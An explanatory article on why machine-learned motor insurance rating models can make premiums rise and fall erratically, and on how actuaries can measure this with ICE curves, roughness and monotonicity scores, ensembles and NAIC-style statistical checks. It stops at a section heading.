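# Erratic premiums from machine-learned insurance rating models: explainability and fairness requirements

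## How a rating model sets a premium, and why premiums change

An insurance premium is the price of cover, usually for one year, and the insurer has to set it before knowing what the cover will cost. It uses a rating model, a formula that calculates an expected claims cost from what is known about the policyholder, the vehicle and the address. Each characteristic in the formula, such as driver age, is a rating factor. Insurers have long built these models for household motor and home cover by regression, which produces tables that an actuary can read line by line and correct by hand.

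Neural networks can predict claims more accurately than those tables. They can also respond unevenly to a single rating factor, so a motorist who has had no accident and kept the same car may pay more one year and less the next. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, point out that such swings are hard to explain to customers and consider the lack of a method for preventing them a significant barrier to using neural networks in insurance. Motor premiums are especially prone to these swings because several of their rating factors change at every renewal.

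### From claims to a price

Insurers usually estimate two quantities separately. Claim frequency is the number of claims per year of cover, and claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, write the technical price, meaning the part of the premium that pays for expected claims, as the product of the two:

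technical price = E(N/e) × E(L/N | N > 0)

Here N is the number of claims, L is their total cost, e is the exposure (the time at risk, in years) and E stands for an expected value. The product holds if frequency and severity are independent, an assumption that some actuarial models drop.

The standard tool for both halves is the generalized linear model, or GLM. For frequency the actuary typically assumes that claim counts follow a Poisson distribution. For severity the usual choice is a distribution with a long right tail, such as the gamma, and only policyholders with at least one claim contribute data. With a logarithmic link, the model has the form

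ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

where μ is the predicted frequency or severity, and each z equals 1 if the policyholder falls in a given category (aged 18 to 25, say) and 0 if not. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

μ = exp(β₀) × exp(β₁z₁) × exp(β₂z₂) × …

The first term is the base value. Each later term is a relativity, which multiplies the base according to the value of a rating factor. For example, a category with a coefficient of 0.405 has a relativity of 1.50, and policyholders outside that category get a multiplier of 1. The frequency model also includes the logarithm of exposure as a fixed term, so six months of cover has half the expected claims of a full year.

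The invented figures below price one young driver with an old car in the country.

| | Frequency | Severity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.08 claims a year | €1,500 | €120 |
| Driver aged 22 | × 1.50 | × 1.10 | × 1.65 |
| Car ten years old | × 0.90 | × 0.80 | × 0.72 |
| Rural address | × 0.80 | × 1.05 | × 0.84 |
| Result | 0.0864 claims a year | €1,386 | €119.75 |

To the technical price the insurer adds expenses, tax, a margin and whatever adjustment the marketing department wants.

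Driver age is continuous, but a tariff table needs categories. Henckaerts and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each continuous factor and then use a decision tree to cut the curve into bins, each with its own relativity. The resulting tariff also has jumps, at the edges of the bins, but anyone can find them in the table and an actuary can change them. If cars aged five, six and seven years have relativities of 1.12, 1.19 and 1.09, the actuary can change the middle one to 1.11 without altering any other rating factor. According to Richman and Wüthrich, actuaries ordinarily fit the GLM without constraints and then force the coefficients into the desired shape.

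### Why a neural network has no relativities to edit

A fully connected neural network passes the rating factors through several layers of small calculations, called units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function φ:

unit output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The network that Richman and Wüthrich use for motor claims has three such layers, with 32, 16 and 8 units. Their φ replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Five numerical rating factors go in directly. Four categorical factors, such as vehicle brand, go in as five numbers each, which are adjusted during training along with the rest of the network. That makes 25 inputs and, by their formula for network size, 1,505 weights and constants, not counting the numbers that represent the categories.

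In the last step, the network takes a weighted sum of the eight final units and applies the exponential function, as a GLM does with its categories. But each unit already mixes driver age, vehicle age, region and the other factors, so exp(w) for a final unit is not the relativity of anything an actuary could name. The actuary also cannot fix a bump at vehicle age six by changing a weight, because the same weight affects the response to other factors, for many other policyholders.

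GLMs and networks also differ in a way that matters for renewals. In a GLM without interaction terms, a car turning six changes every owner's expected claims by the same percentage, whereas in a network the percentage can differ between owners. The insurer can still measure the change for one policyholder by varying one factor and holding the others fixed. Plotting the results gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and roughness means irregular movement between neighbouring points on that curve. Training can also penalise roughness directly. Here, an unconstrained network is one trained only to predict claims, with no condition on the shape of its response.

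### How many insurers rate with machine learning

The broker WTW surveyed 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada for its 2026 report. According to Insurance Journal (2026), close to 80% of them rely on advanced rating and pricing models, another 11% plan to introduce them soon, and every personal motor insurer in the survey already uses advanced pricing analytics. *WTW Survey Highlights Growing AI and Analytics Adoption by Insurers* (2026) describes the 80% as users of risk pricing models "such as generalized linear models". The figure therefore includes insurers whose rates come from the kind of table shown above, so it does not measure how many insurers use machine learning in rating.

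The machine-learning methods that WTW singles out are mostly used outside rating. Insurers favour gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees, for underwriting scores and fraud detection because they predict better than GLMs. More than half of the respondents use large language models or other generative AI, and about two thirds use AI to write or debug code. These uses do not put a neural network's curve into the rating plan, though they can still do harm, since an underwriting score can affect whether a customer gets an offer at all. The safest reading is that, at least in North America, GLMs remain common in rating and neural networks are candidates to replace or supplement them. A sample of 59 is too small for a finer estimate.

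### The French bonus-malus scale

Most published experiments on uneven pricing use data from France, where a driver's bonus-malus score is a rating factor. The score falls after claim-free years and rises after at-fault claims. According to Service-Public's *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*, an official guide for French motorists, a new driver starts with a coefficient of 1.00. Each year without an at-fault accident multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each at-fault accident multiplies it by 1.25. It cannot fall below 0.50 or rise above 3.50. Researchers commonly multiply the coefficient by 100, so the score starts at 100 and ranges from 50 to 350.

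Rounding to two decimals makes the steps slightly uneven. If a driver never has an accident, the coefficient falls from 1.00 to 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51, and reaches 0.50 at the thirteenth renewal. An accident at 0.68 raises the coefficient to 0.85, and the driver then needs four claim-free years to get back to 0.68.

The regulation, reproduced in full in French Business Law's *Article Annexe à l’article A121-1 of the French Insurance Code*, includes exceptions. A driver only partly at fault receives half the increase. After two consecutive claim-free years, a driver's coefficient cannot exceed 1.00. A driver who has held a coefficient of 0.50 for at least three years pays no increase for the first accident afterwards. The accident count covers the twelve months ending two months before the renewal date, so a crash in the last weeks of a policy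 year affects the renewal a year later.

French law requires insurers to multiply a reference premium by this coefficient. Insurers set the reference premium freely, from characteristics such as the vehicle, the area and the annual mileage. They have no say in the coefficient; a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale confirms that regulation fixes its calculation for every insurer. A driver can work out next year's coefficient with simple arithmetic.

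The neural network experiments instead feed the score to the model as one more input for predicting claim frequency. An unconstrained network's predictions need not follow the legal scale, or even rise with the score, so it may predict more claims at 57 than at 60. In France the legal multiplier would still apply to the reference premium, and an insurer that also used the score to set that premium would risk charging for the same accidents twice. Where no law fixes the scale, the network's predictions could determine how the price varies with the score. The French experiments are therefore better evidence of how networks behave than of what French customers pay.

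### Three causes of a premium change

A customer who opens a renewal notice sees one new number, but three different things may have moved it. Write the premium as B × R(x), where B is the overall rate level, x is the policyholder's set of rating factors and R is the model's multiplier for that set. With 1 for last year and 2 for this year,

new premium ÷ old premium = (B₂ ÷ B₁) × (R₂(x₂) ÷ R₁(x₂)) × (R₁(x₂) ÷ R₁(x₁))

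**The overall rate level can change.** The ratio B₂ ÷ B₁ is the same for everybody. Insurers raise it when repairs, injuries or thefts cost more across the whole portfolio. Applied Systems' *Applied Rating Index Q4 2025 Results Released* (2026) reports that average personal motor premiums in the last quarter of 2025 were 17.1% higher than a year earlier in Ontario and 11.1% higher in Alberta. These averages also change with the mix of drivers and cars, so they only approximate a change in rate level.

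**A revised model.** The middle ratio compares the new model with the old one for the same person on the same day. It differs between customers, and some will gain while others lose. With neural networks, the ratio can change even when the data have not. Richman and Wüthrich trained one network design ten times, with random starting weights and random batches of data, and the average curves for driver age and vehicle power differed in shape between runs.

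In the last ratio, the model is fixed and only the policyholder's details change. The driver and the car are each a year older, and the bonus-malus score has gone up or down. Population density, vehicle power and region stay the same until the policyholder moves house or buys another car. Richman and Wüthrich therefore treat driver age, vehicle age and bonus-malus score as the factors for which smoothness matters most commercially.

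Suppose a €600 premium meets a 4% rise in the overall level, a revised model that adds 3% for this customer, and a 5% reduction for a claim-free year. The new premium is 600 × 1.04 × 1.03 × 0.95, or about €611. The customer sees a rise of less than 2% after a year of careful driving and may well ask what happened to the discount. (The split depends slightly on the order of the steps: measuring the customer's move on the new model's curve would generally give other figures for the second and third parts.)

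Roughness shows most directly in the third cause. Suppose a network's multipliers for a car aged five, six and seven are 1.00, 1.06 and 0.98 (again invented figures), and everything else stays fixed. A premium of €600 at age five rises by 6% to €636 at age six, then drops by about 7.5% to €588 at age seven. An owner might expect the overall fall of 2% as the car ages, but not the rise in between. A change in the overall level could not produce this pattern from the curve, because it scales every point alike. A revised model could, but the insurer would at least know about the revision, whereas here the premium rises and falls without the insurer changing anything.

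This is harder to see in real renewals because several factors change at once. A 5% claim-free reduction can hide a 4% increase at a certain vehicle age. The increase is then visible only to a neighbour whose score has already reached the floor and who gets no further reduction. The three-way split also works only within one insurer, so it doesn't apply when a customer switches. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why the same insurance risk can now produce very different prices* that two insurers may reach different conclusions about the same person because they hold different data and their models interpret it differently.

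### The French motor dataset

Researchers usually test rating models on the French motor third-party liability dataset, which comes with the CASdatasets package for the R programming language. Third-party liability cover pays for injury and damage that the driver causes to others. Richman and Wüthrich use a cleaned version of the dataset, training on about nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest.

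| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 610,206 | 67,801 |
| Exposure (years) | 322,392 | 35,967 |
| Claims | 23,737 | 2,644 |
| Claims per year of exposure | 7.36% | 7.35% |

The average record covers a little over half a year, and at least 96% of records contain no claim. Each record holds nine rating factors: bonus-malus score, driver age, vehicle age, vehicle power, population density, fuel type, vehicle brand, region and area code.

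Richman and Wüthrich predict claim frequency from these data, not severity. A 6% jump in one of their curves therefore becomes a 6% jump in the technical price only if expected severity does not change at the same point. When they plot observed claim frequency against each numerical factor in turn, it moves somewhat erratically, especially at values with little exposure. So some of the unevenness in a trained network's predictions may come from chance in the claims of a few hundred drivers, and some may reflect real differences in risk.

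## Measuring how unevenly a model responds to one rating factor

Whether erratic claim frequencies in the data lead to erratic premiums depends on the fitted model, so the actuary has to measure how the model responds as one rating factor changes. This requires only running the model on altered records, and it works the same way for a GLM, a neural network or a set of decision trees.

### Building the curves

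The obvious factors to measure first are driver age, vehicle age and bonus-malus score, the three that change from one renewal to the next. Population density and vehicle power can follow.

For each factor the actuary chooses a grid of values a₁, …, a_K, such as the scores 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80. The actuary then copies one policyholder's record K times, writes a different grid value into each copy, leaves every other entry alone and runs the model on all the copies. The predictions form that policyholder's ICE curve:

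cᵢ(u) = f(a_u, xᵢ), for u = 1, …, K

Here f is the model and xᵢ stands for policyholder i's other rating factors. Every copy should have a full year of exposure, because otherwise part-year policies would have lower curves for reasons unrelated to risk. Partial dependence is the average of the curves over all n policyholders:

PD(u) = (1/n) × (c₁(u) + c₂(u) + … + cₙ(u))

With a five-point grid, the French test set of 67,801 records needs 339,005 predictions for each factor.

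The curves of high-risk and low-risk policyholders lie far apart on a plot, which makes their shapes hard to compare. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), which introduced ICE plots, subtracts from each curve its value at a common starting point. Dividing by that value is more natural for insurance prices. Each curve then starts at 1.00 and gives a series of relativities for one person.

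### Scoring direction and roughness

The first difference is the change from one grid value to the next:

Δ¹c(u) = c(u) − c(u−1)

Its sign gives the direction. If predicted claims should rise with the factor, as they should with a worsening bonus-malus score, a monotonicity score adds up all the falls:

M = sum over u = 2, …, K of max(−Δ¹c(u), 0)

A score of zero means that the curve never moves the wrong way.

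For roughness the actuary takes differences twice more. The second difference is the change in the first difference, the third difference is the change in the second, and the roughness score is the sum of the squared third differences:

R = sum over u = 4, …, K of (Δ³c(u))²

Richman and Wüthrich use both quantities, with adjustable weights, as training penalties in their constrained network, ICEnet. The roughness term comes from Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, a 1920s technique that actuaries have long used on mortality tables. Third differences are zero for a straight line or a curve that bends at a constant rate, so a discount that shrinks steadily from year to year does not count as rough. Squaring the differences gives one large break more weight than several small ones.

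An actuary needs to measure both roughness and movement in the wrong direction. Relativities that fall in a straight line as the bonus-malus score worsens have a roughness of zero, but every step is in the wrong direction. A curve that is flat before and after a single rise of 0.10 has a roughness of 0.06, even though it never moves in the wrong direction.

### A €600 policy over four claim-free years

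Suppose a driver starts at a score of 100 with a premium of €600 and has no accident for four years. The table compares two invented models when only the score changes.

| Score | Rough model: relativity | Premium | Change | Smooth model: relativity | Premium | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | €600 | | 1.000 | €600 | |
| 95 | 0.91 | €546 | −9.0% | 0.950 | €570 | −5.0% |
| 90 | 0.97 | €582 | +6.6% | 0.910 | €546 | −4.2% |
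| 85 | 0.86 | €516 | −11.3% | 0.875 | €525 | −3.8% |
| 80 | 0.90 | €540 | +4.7% | 0.845 | €507 | −3.4% |

Under the rough model, two of the four claim-free years end in a price rise. The differences along the two curves are as follows.

| | Rough model | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| First differences | −0.09, +0.06, −0.11, +0.04 | −0.05, −0.04, −0.035, −0.03 |
| Second differences | +0.15, −0.17, +0.15 | +0.01, +0.005, +0.005 |
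| Third differences | −0.32, +0.32 | −0.005, 0 |
| Roughness | 0.2048 | 0.000025 |

The rough curve scores about 8,000 times higher. To compute the monotonicity score, M, the actuary reads the curve in the other direction, from 80 up to 100. The rough model's predictions then fall by 0.04 and 0.06 where they should rise, so its M is 0.10. The smooth model's M is zero.

The roughness score depends on the units used. If the actuary computes it from the premiums in euros, both results grow by a factor of 600², to 73,728 and 9. Similarly, a policyholder with a high predicted claim frequency gets a high score on the raw predictions even if the curve has an ordinary shape. Using relativities avoids this problem. A longer grid also adds more terms to the sum, so scores are comparable only between curves on the same grid. No particular value of R marks the point where a customer would complain, so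 it makes sense to also report the largest wrong-way change in per cent.

### How an average hides individual curves

A second policyholder has the same predicted claims at a score of 100, and relativities under the rough model of 1.00, 0.99, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.79. This customer's premium falls from €600 to €594 and then €510, rises by 4.7% to €534, and drops to €474. The curve's roughness is 0.1985, almost as high as the first customer's. But the average of the two customers' curves is 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.875 and 0.845, which matches the smooth model in the table exactly. An actuary who looked only at partial dependence would see a roughness of 0.000025 and approve a model that treats both customers erratically.

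Because the score is a sum of squares, the roughness of an average curve is never greater than the average roughness of the individual curves. If a partial dependence curve is rough, at least some customers must therefore have rough curves. A smooth one is only weak evidence that individual curves are smooth, because their bumps can cancel when averaged.

Averaging can also hide the direction of an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which an input raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it equally steeply for the rest. The direction depended on the value of another input. When they fitted a gradient boosting model, its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the input had no effect, while the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling one. They also plot the slope of each ICE curve and the standard deviation of the slopes at each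 point. For a rating model, this plot would show the scores or ages at which the slopes of customers' curves differ most.

The insurer should therefore score every policyholder and examine the whole distribution, including the worst cases. A useful figure for management is the share of customers whose premium would rise by more than, say, 3% after a claim-free year. Richman and Wüthrich scored each record in the French test set and plotted the worst curves from one unconstrained network. Contrary to expectation, the predicted claim frequency fell as population density increased for one of these policyholders, and as vehicle power increased for another.

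### What unconstrained models do

Richman and Wüthrich trained ten unconstrained networks on the French data. The partial dependence curves for bonus-malus score, population density and vehicle age were visibly rough and in places moved in the wrong direction. Each curve averaged over the whole test set, so the individual curves behind it must have been at least as rough on average. Richman and Wüthrich judge that the resulting price changes would be unacceptable as scores are updated or cars age.

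The ten networks were almost equally accurate, although their curves for driver age and vehicle power differed in shape. Their deviance loss on the test set averaged 0.2387, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.0004. An insurer choosing among such networks by accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer one, but the choice could change what a particular driver pays.

Regression trees, which divide policyholders into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, can also have this problem, as neural networks do. Henckaerts and colleagues fitted a single tree to a Belgian insurer's 1997 motor portfolio of 163,212 policyholders and plotted ICE curves for 1,000 of those policyholders. On average, predicted claim frequency rose as the bonus-malus level worsened, but for some policyholders it fell. An insurer using this tree would charge those people less for a worse claims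 history.

This can happen because a tree gives each final group a prediction close to that group's observed claim frequency. A question about the bonus-malus level sends policyholders down different branches, and the later questions on each branch may concern different factors. A driver whose level worsens can therefore land in a group that happens to have had fewer claims.

Both studies show that unconstrained models can respond erratically to a rating factor on real portfolios. They do not show how many of a typical insurer's customers would notice, because each study covers one portfolio and most insurers would correct such curves before using them. Henckaerts and colleagues say that in practice an actuary would impose monotonicity on a factor like this one, but they left that constraint out of their analysis.

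### Where the unevenness comes from

One cause of an uneven response is that claims are rare and mostly a matter of chance. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, found that replacing a network's predictions on the French data with a single average frequency for everybody, which ignores the rating factors, raised the test loss by only 6.7%. At the French claim frequency, a thousand years of cover produce about 74 claims, with a standard deviation of nearly 9, or 12%. Two neighbouring vehicle ages with that much exposure each could easily differ by 10% through chance, and a flexible model may reproduce part of the difference.

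The data become sparser still when the effect of one factor depends on another, which is called an interaction. For example, a car's age may matter more for young drivers. The model must then estimate a separate curve for each kind of policyholder from fewer claims. Some of the resulting bumps may be real. In a gradient boosting model of the Belgian portfolio, Henckaerts and colleagues found a large bump for young policyholders with cars between 5 and 15 years old, and they suggest it could come from new drivers who buy their first car second-hand.

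A neural network's predictions also vary with its random starting weights and batches. Training stops early, before the network fits the noise in its data, so different starting weights lead to different final weights with nearly the same loss. The resulting networks give similar predictions where there are many claims, but where there are few, their predictions can differ without much effect on overall accuracy.

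The same thing happens outside insurance. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares repeated training runs on simulated patients and on a clinical dataset. Predictions for the same person varied more with neural networks than with logistic regression, a close relative of the GLMs used in insurance. Some of this variation remained when the runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. The training sets held 500 or 5,000 people, far fewer than a motor portfolio, so the amount of variation may not carry over to insurance.

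Comparing two fits is easier with a GLM because the actuary can set the coefficients side by side. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) argues that black-box models don't allow this structural comparison, so insurers have to compare predictions whenever they retrain. They can do so by overlaying one policyholder's ICE curves from several runs, which also shows where along the rating factor the predictions differ.

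### Averaging several networks

A simple remedy for run-to-run differences is to train the same network M times with different seeds and average the predictions:

f̄(x) = (1/M) × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

In *Nagging Predictors*, Richman and Wüthrich (2020) named the method "nagging", from "network aggregating", and tested it on the French data. Accuracy over the whole portfolio settled after about 20 runs, but some individual policies needed up to 400 runs to settle. The portfolio settles sooner because errors on different policies partly cancel in the total.

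To see how far one price depends on the seed, they divided the standard deviation of a policy's predictions across 400 runs by their mean. The ratio was below 20% for about 73% of the test policies, and above 100% for 11 of them. Averaging M independent runs divides it by the square root of M. A policy with a ratio of 20% therefore still has an uncertainty of about 4.5% after 20 runs, close to the size of a whole claim-free discount, and reaches 1% only after 400. (The step between two neighbouring scores may be more certain than this, since an error in one run often shifts both points together.)

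The 11 worst policies all covered cars of age zero, as did 1,163 of the 1,423 policies with a ratio above 40%. New cars have a very different claim frequency from the rest of the French portfolio, so the curve has to turn sharply between ages zero and one. Every owner of a new car passes through that turn at an early renewal.

Many studies use far fewer runs. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) averages predictions over five seeds, which would leave an uncertainty of about 9% for the policy in this example. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) trains each network three times and averages the losses. Averaging losses gives a fairer estimate of a network design's accuracy, but it does not make individual prices more stable.

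*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, can make any algorithm with bounded predictions stable across random seeds. The predictions of a claims network with an exponential output have no upper bound, so the result would apply only if the insurer capped them.

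An insurer is unlikely to want to run 400 networks for every quote. Richman and Wüthrich trained one more network to reproduce the average prediction of the 400 and lost only a little accuracy.

Averaging does not remove a bump that appears in every run. All the networks learn from the same claims, and if each predicts 4% more claims at vehicle age six, the average does too. In the ICEnet study, Richman and Wüthrich trained a network to reproduce the average of their ten unconstrained runs, and its partial dependence curves were still less smooth than those of the best constrained network. The insurer should therefore calculate both scores on the averaged model that will set the prices.

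### Where the measurements can mislead

An ICE curve changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, so it can include combinations that no real driver has. Richman and Wüthrich point out that the French data have no drivers under 25 at the lowest bonus-malus score of 50. A network will still produce a prediction for a 20-year-old with that score, but there are no claims to check it against. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) reports a few very young drivers at 50, but so few would hardly make the prediction reliable.

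Partial dependence has the same problem. To calculate the curve for driver age at the teenage end, it treats every experienced driver with a bonus-malus score of 50 as a teenager. Richman and Wüthrich compared this curve with a conditional average, which uses only the combinations that occur at each age. The two differed considerably for young drivers, and the conditional average stayed much closer to the observed claim frequency. For the bonus-malus score, the two curves were similar.

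The conditional average describes well what 20-year-olds cost, but it is the wrong tool for a renewal because its slope between ages 20 and 30 mixes the effect of age with that of the better bonus-malus scores older drivers have earned. For price changes, it is better to keep the ICE curve and restrict it to values the customer can reach. A French driver with a bonus-malus score of 80 normally moves to 76 after a claim-free year or to 100 after one at-fault accident. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each policyholder's actual value on the curve, so that readers can see which parts lie far from any data.

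Even when a factor takes only reachable values, other factors change with it. By the time a driver goes from 100 to 80, both the driver and the car are four years older. A second run of the model with all three factors changing together is useful because it gives the sequence of premiums the customer would pay. The separate ICE curves help to find which factor caused a jump.

The difference formulas assume equal steps, so on an uneven grid even a straight line can appear rough. Suppose the relativity is exactly one hundredth of the bonus-malus score and the grid is 50, 54, 60 and 100. The relativities are then 0.50, 0.54, 0.60 and 1.00, the third difference is 0.32, and the roughness is 0.1024, half that of the erratic curve in the worked example. This problem arises in practice because Richman and Wüthrich place their grid points at quantiles of the data, which lie close together where customers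 are common and far apart elsewhere. The measure can also miss a bump that falls in a wide gap between two grid points.

For driver age and vehicle age, a grid with a point for every year solves this. For other factors, the actuary can divide each difference by the distance it covers, which brings the straight line's score back to zero. On the French bonus-malus scale, claim-free steps shrink from five points to one, so the actuary can use scores spaced equally in points to measure the shape of the curve, or the legal sequence of scores to measure how the premium changes from one renewal to the next.

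Both findings on unconstrained models concern only claim frequency. A 6.6% rise in predicted frequency combined with a 4% fall in severity raises the technical price by only 2.3%, and severity can also add irregularities. In the Belgian study, predicted severity did not depend on the bonus-malus level, because the severity trees of Henckaerts and colleagues split only on type of cover and, in two of six cases, on the age of the car. Any fall in predicted frequency at a worse level would therefore have lowered the technical price by the same percentage.

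It is safest to build the ICE curves from the final premium, after expenses and any legal adjustment. If €100 of the €546 premium in the worked example were a fixed expense, a 6.6% rise in expected claims would raise the premium by only 5.4%. In France, the legal coefficient would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 at the same renewal. If it applied to the whole premium, the 6.6% rise would shrink to about 1%, and the driver would still pay slightly more after a year without a claim.

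## Deciding whether a jump in price is justified

A jump in a price curve may reflect a real difference in cost. If owners of six-year-old cars cost an insurer 6% more than owners of five-year-old cars, the insurer has good reason to charge them 6% more. But if the 6% comes from chance variation in the claims data, the insurer is overcharging them. The actuary needs a way to tell these cases apart, and an insurer in the United States may also have to convince a regulator that the jump is justified.

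### The statutory standard

Each US state has its own insurance rating law, but these laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The first two terms mainly concern whether prices overall are too high for the cover or too low to pay the claims. A jump in price between neighbouring values of a rating factor usually raises the question of unfair discrimination. Under the model rating law that the state regulators' association publishes, a price difference is unfairly discriminatory if, after allowing for practical limitations, it fails to reflect equitably the difference in expected losses and expenses.

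This standard compares customers with each other and does not consider what a customer paid last year. Suppose two drivers are identical except that one has a five-year-old car and pays €600, while the other has a six-year-old car and pays €636. The legal question is whether their expected costs differ by about 6%. An erratic renewal price is therefore a legal problem when it overcharges the customer compared with a similar customer. A smooth price curve can fail the same test if it ignores a real difference in cost.

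States differ in when they apply the standard. Some require the regulator's approval before an insurer uses new rates, others let the insurer file the rates and use them at once, and a few require no filing. New York is moving towards earlier review. Simpson (2026) reports in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases* that insurers of private cars there will need approval before any rate increase.

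### The regulators' white paper

State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its white paper on predictive models explains how a reviewer can check a rating model against the statutory standard. NAIC members adopted the final text on 14 April 2021, and NAIC (2025) reprints it in the *Model Review Manual*, a guide for the association's own reviewers.

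The white paper is guidance and cannot change any state's legal standard for approving rates. It contains a short list of best practices and a long list of "information elements", which are items that a reviewer may want from the insurer. The NAIC ranks each element by how early in a review it matters:

- Level 1 information is necessary to begin the review.
- Level 2 is necessary to continue with all but the most basic models.
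- Level 3 is for concerns that the first two levels have not resolved.
- Level 4 covers the finest detail, which reviewers typically request only if they seriously suspect that the rates break the law.

Under best practice 1.c, which deals most directly with erratic premiums, the regulator checks how much individual customers' premiums would change and "how the disruptions can be explained to individual consumers". Explanation is therefore part of the review, but the practice does not state that every unexplained change is unlawful. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a draft from August 2020, has the same wording for this practice but not for the one just before it. The draft had regulators determine "that" a model's inputs are related to expected cost, while the final text has them determine "whether" they are.

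Under element C.7.b, the reviewer finds out whether the insurer has tested for significant premium changes caused by a small change in one characteristic and, if so, obtains the results. The NAIC suggests checking a graph of each factor's relativities for large differences between adjacent values and judging whether those differences are "reasonable and credible". A 6% rise at vehicle age six, for example, could fail this test because it has no sensible explanation or because too few claims support it.

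Element C.7.b is only Level 3, so a reviewer who sees no other problem may never ask about it. The element also assumes that each value of a factor has one relativity. For a neural network, the insurer should instead report the distribution of gaps across policyholders' ICE curves.

The white paper's glossary defines a "rational explanation" as a plausible account that connects a variable, or its treatment, with real-world circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk of loss. A consumer or other educated layperson should be able to understand it easily. It need not prove causation, but it should give enough confidence that the choice is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary. The NAIC uses "treatment" to mean the way an aspect of rating affects a customer's premium. For example, "older cars have different claims" may explain why vehicle age is in the model, but it does not explain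 a treatment in which the price rises at six years and falls at seven.

### Five checks, in order

The table arranges the NAIC's questions as a test for a single price jump, which the NAIC itself does not do. It lists the checks in a practical order and pairs each with the closest element in the white paper's appendix for GLMs.

| Check | What the insurer should establish | Closest NAIC element | Level |
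|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Both values have enough claims | C.4.a, credibility of the output | 2 |
| Confidence interval | Chance alone is an unlikely cause | B.4.b, tests of significance | 1 |
| Expected direction | The price moves the way the risk should | C.2.a, relationship to the risk of loss | 2 |
| Persistence | The jump recurs across years and training runs | B.4.g, stability over time | 2 |
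| Plausible reason | A layperson could understand the cause | B.3.d, rational explanation | 3 |

The first check is how much data supports the price jump, because the other checks mean little without enough data. The NAIC warns that GLMs effectively treat their data as fully credible, whatever the amount. An estimate based on 30 claims looks as firm in the rating table as one based on 3,000. A neural network's predictions have the same weakness because they come without a margin of error.

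A traditional actuarial rule gives full credibility to a claim frequency estimated from 1,082 claims, because the estimate then has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true frequency. The rule applies to a single estimate, but the difference between two estimates combines the errors in both, so the margin grows to about 7% when each is based on 1,082 claims. An insurer could follow the rule at every vehicle age and still have no good evidence for a 5% jump between two of them.

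The next table shows how many claims each of two values needs for an observed gap of a given size to just reach the usual 95% standard. The exposure column uses the French claim frequency of 7.36% a year.

| Observed gap | Claims needed at each value | Years of exposure at each value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,228 | 43,900 |
| 10% | 846 | 11,500 |
| 25% | 155 | 2,100 |

Even with 3,228 claims at each value, the insurer would miss a real 5% gap about half the time. The French training set has 23,737 claims in total, enough for only seven values with that many claims each. A dataset of this size therefore cannot confirm most 5% jumps between single years of vehicle age or single points of bonus-malus score.

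For the confidence interval, the actuary first has to remove the effect of the other rating factors. Let O₁ and O₂ be the numbers of claims observed at the two values. The actuary then runs the model on the same policies with the tested factor set to one common value for everyone, and adds up the predicted claims to get E₁ and E₂. The adjusted jump is

J = (O₂ ÷ E₂) ÷ (O₁ ÷ E₁)

and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from

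J × exp(−1.96 × √(1/O₁ + 1/O₂)) to J × exp(+1.96 × √(1/O₁ + 1/O₂))

The formula assumes that claim counts follow a Poisson distribution and that E₁ and E₂ are exact. Real claim counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which makes the true interval wider.

The claims should come from records that were not used to train the network. If the network learned a bump from an unlucky year, that year's claims will also show the bump. The number of gaps the actuary tests also matters, because among 100 gaps with no real difference in risk, about five will pass at the 95% level by chance. The NAIC generally advises reviewers to question p-values above 5%, and notes that a stricter threshold may be reasonable when the insurer evaluated many candidate variables. The same reasoning applies when an actuary searches a whole set of curves for jumps.

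For the third check, the actuary should write down the expected direction before looking at the curve, because it is easy to invent a reason afterwards. A worse bonus-malus score should mean more claims. For driver age, expected claims may fall through the twenties and rise again in old age. The NAIC also compares the model's direction with a simple one-factor analysis. If that analysis gives a relativity of 1.5 and the model gives 1.25, the model has plausibly adjusted for other factors. If the analysis instead gives 0.7, the two results point in opposite directions and the reviewer may question the model's result.

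The first part of testing persistence is to calculate J separately for each year of claims. The NAIC gives the example of a winter storm in one year out of five, which can distort both the data used to build a model and the data used to test it. A jump that reverses from year to year is a poor basis for next year's premium. Instability over time does not always count against a model, though, since new vehicle technology can change claims.

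The second part is to train the network again with different random seeds and see whether the jump remains. This measures only the variation from training. To include variation in the data, the actuary can borrow a method from the NAIC appendix on regularized GLMs, which is to refit the model on at least 100 random resamples and plot the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. If a coefficient's range includes both negative and positive values, reviewers should examine it more closely. With a network, the actuary should calculate the jump within each refit and take percentiles of the jumps, because separate bands for the values on either side of the jump would overstate the uncertainty whenever an error moves both together.

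The plausible reason comes last so that a good story cannot stand in for missing evidence.

### A real step and a false one

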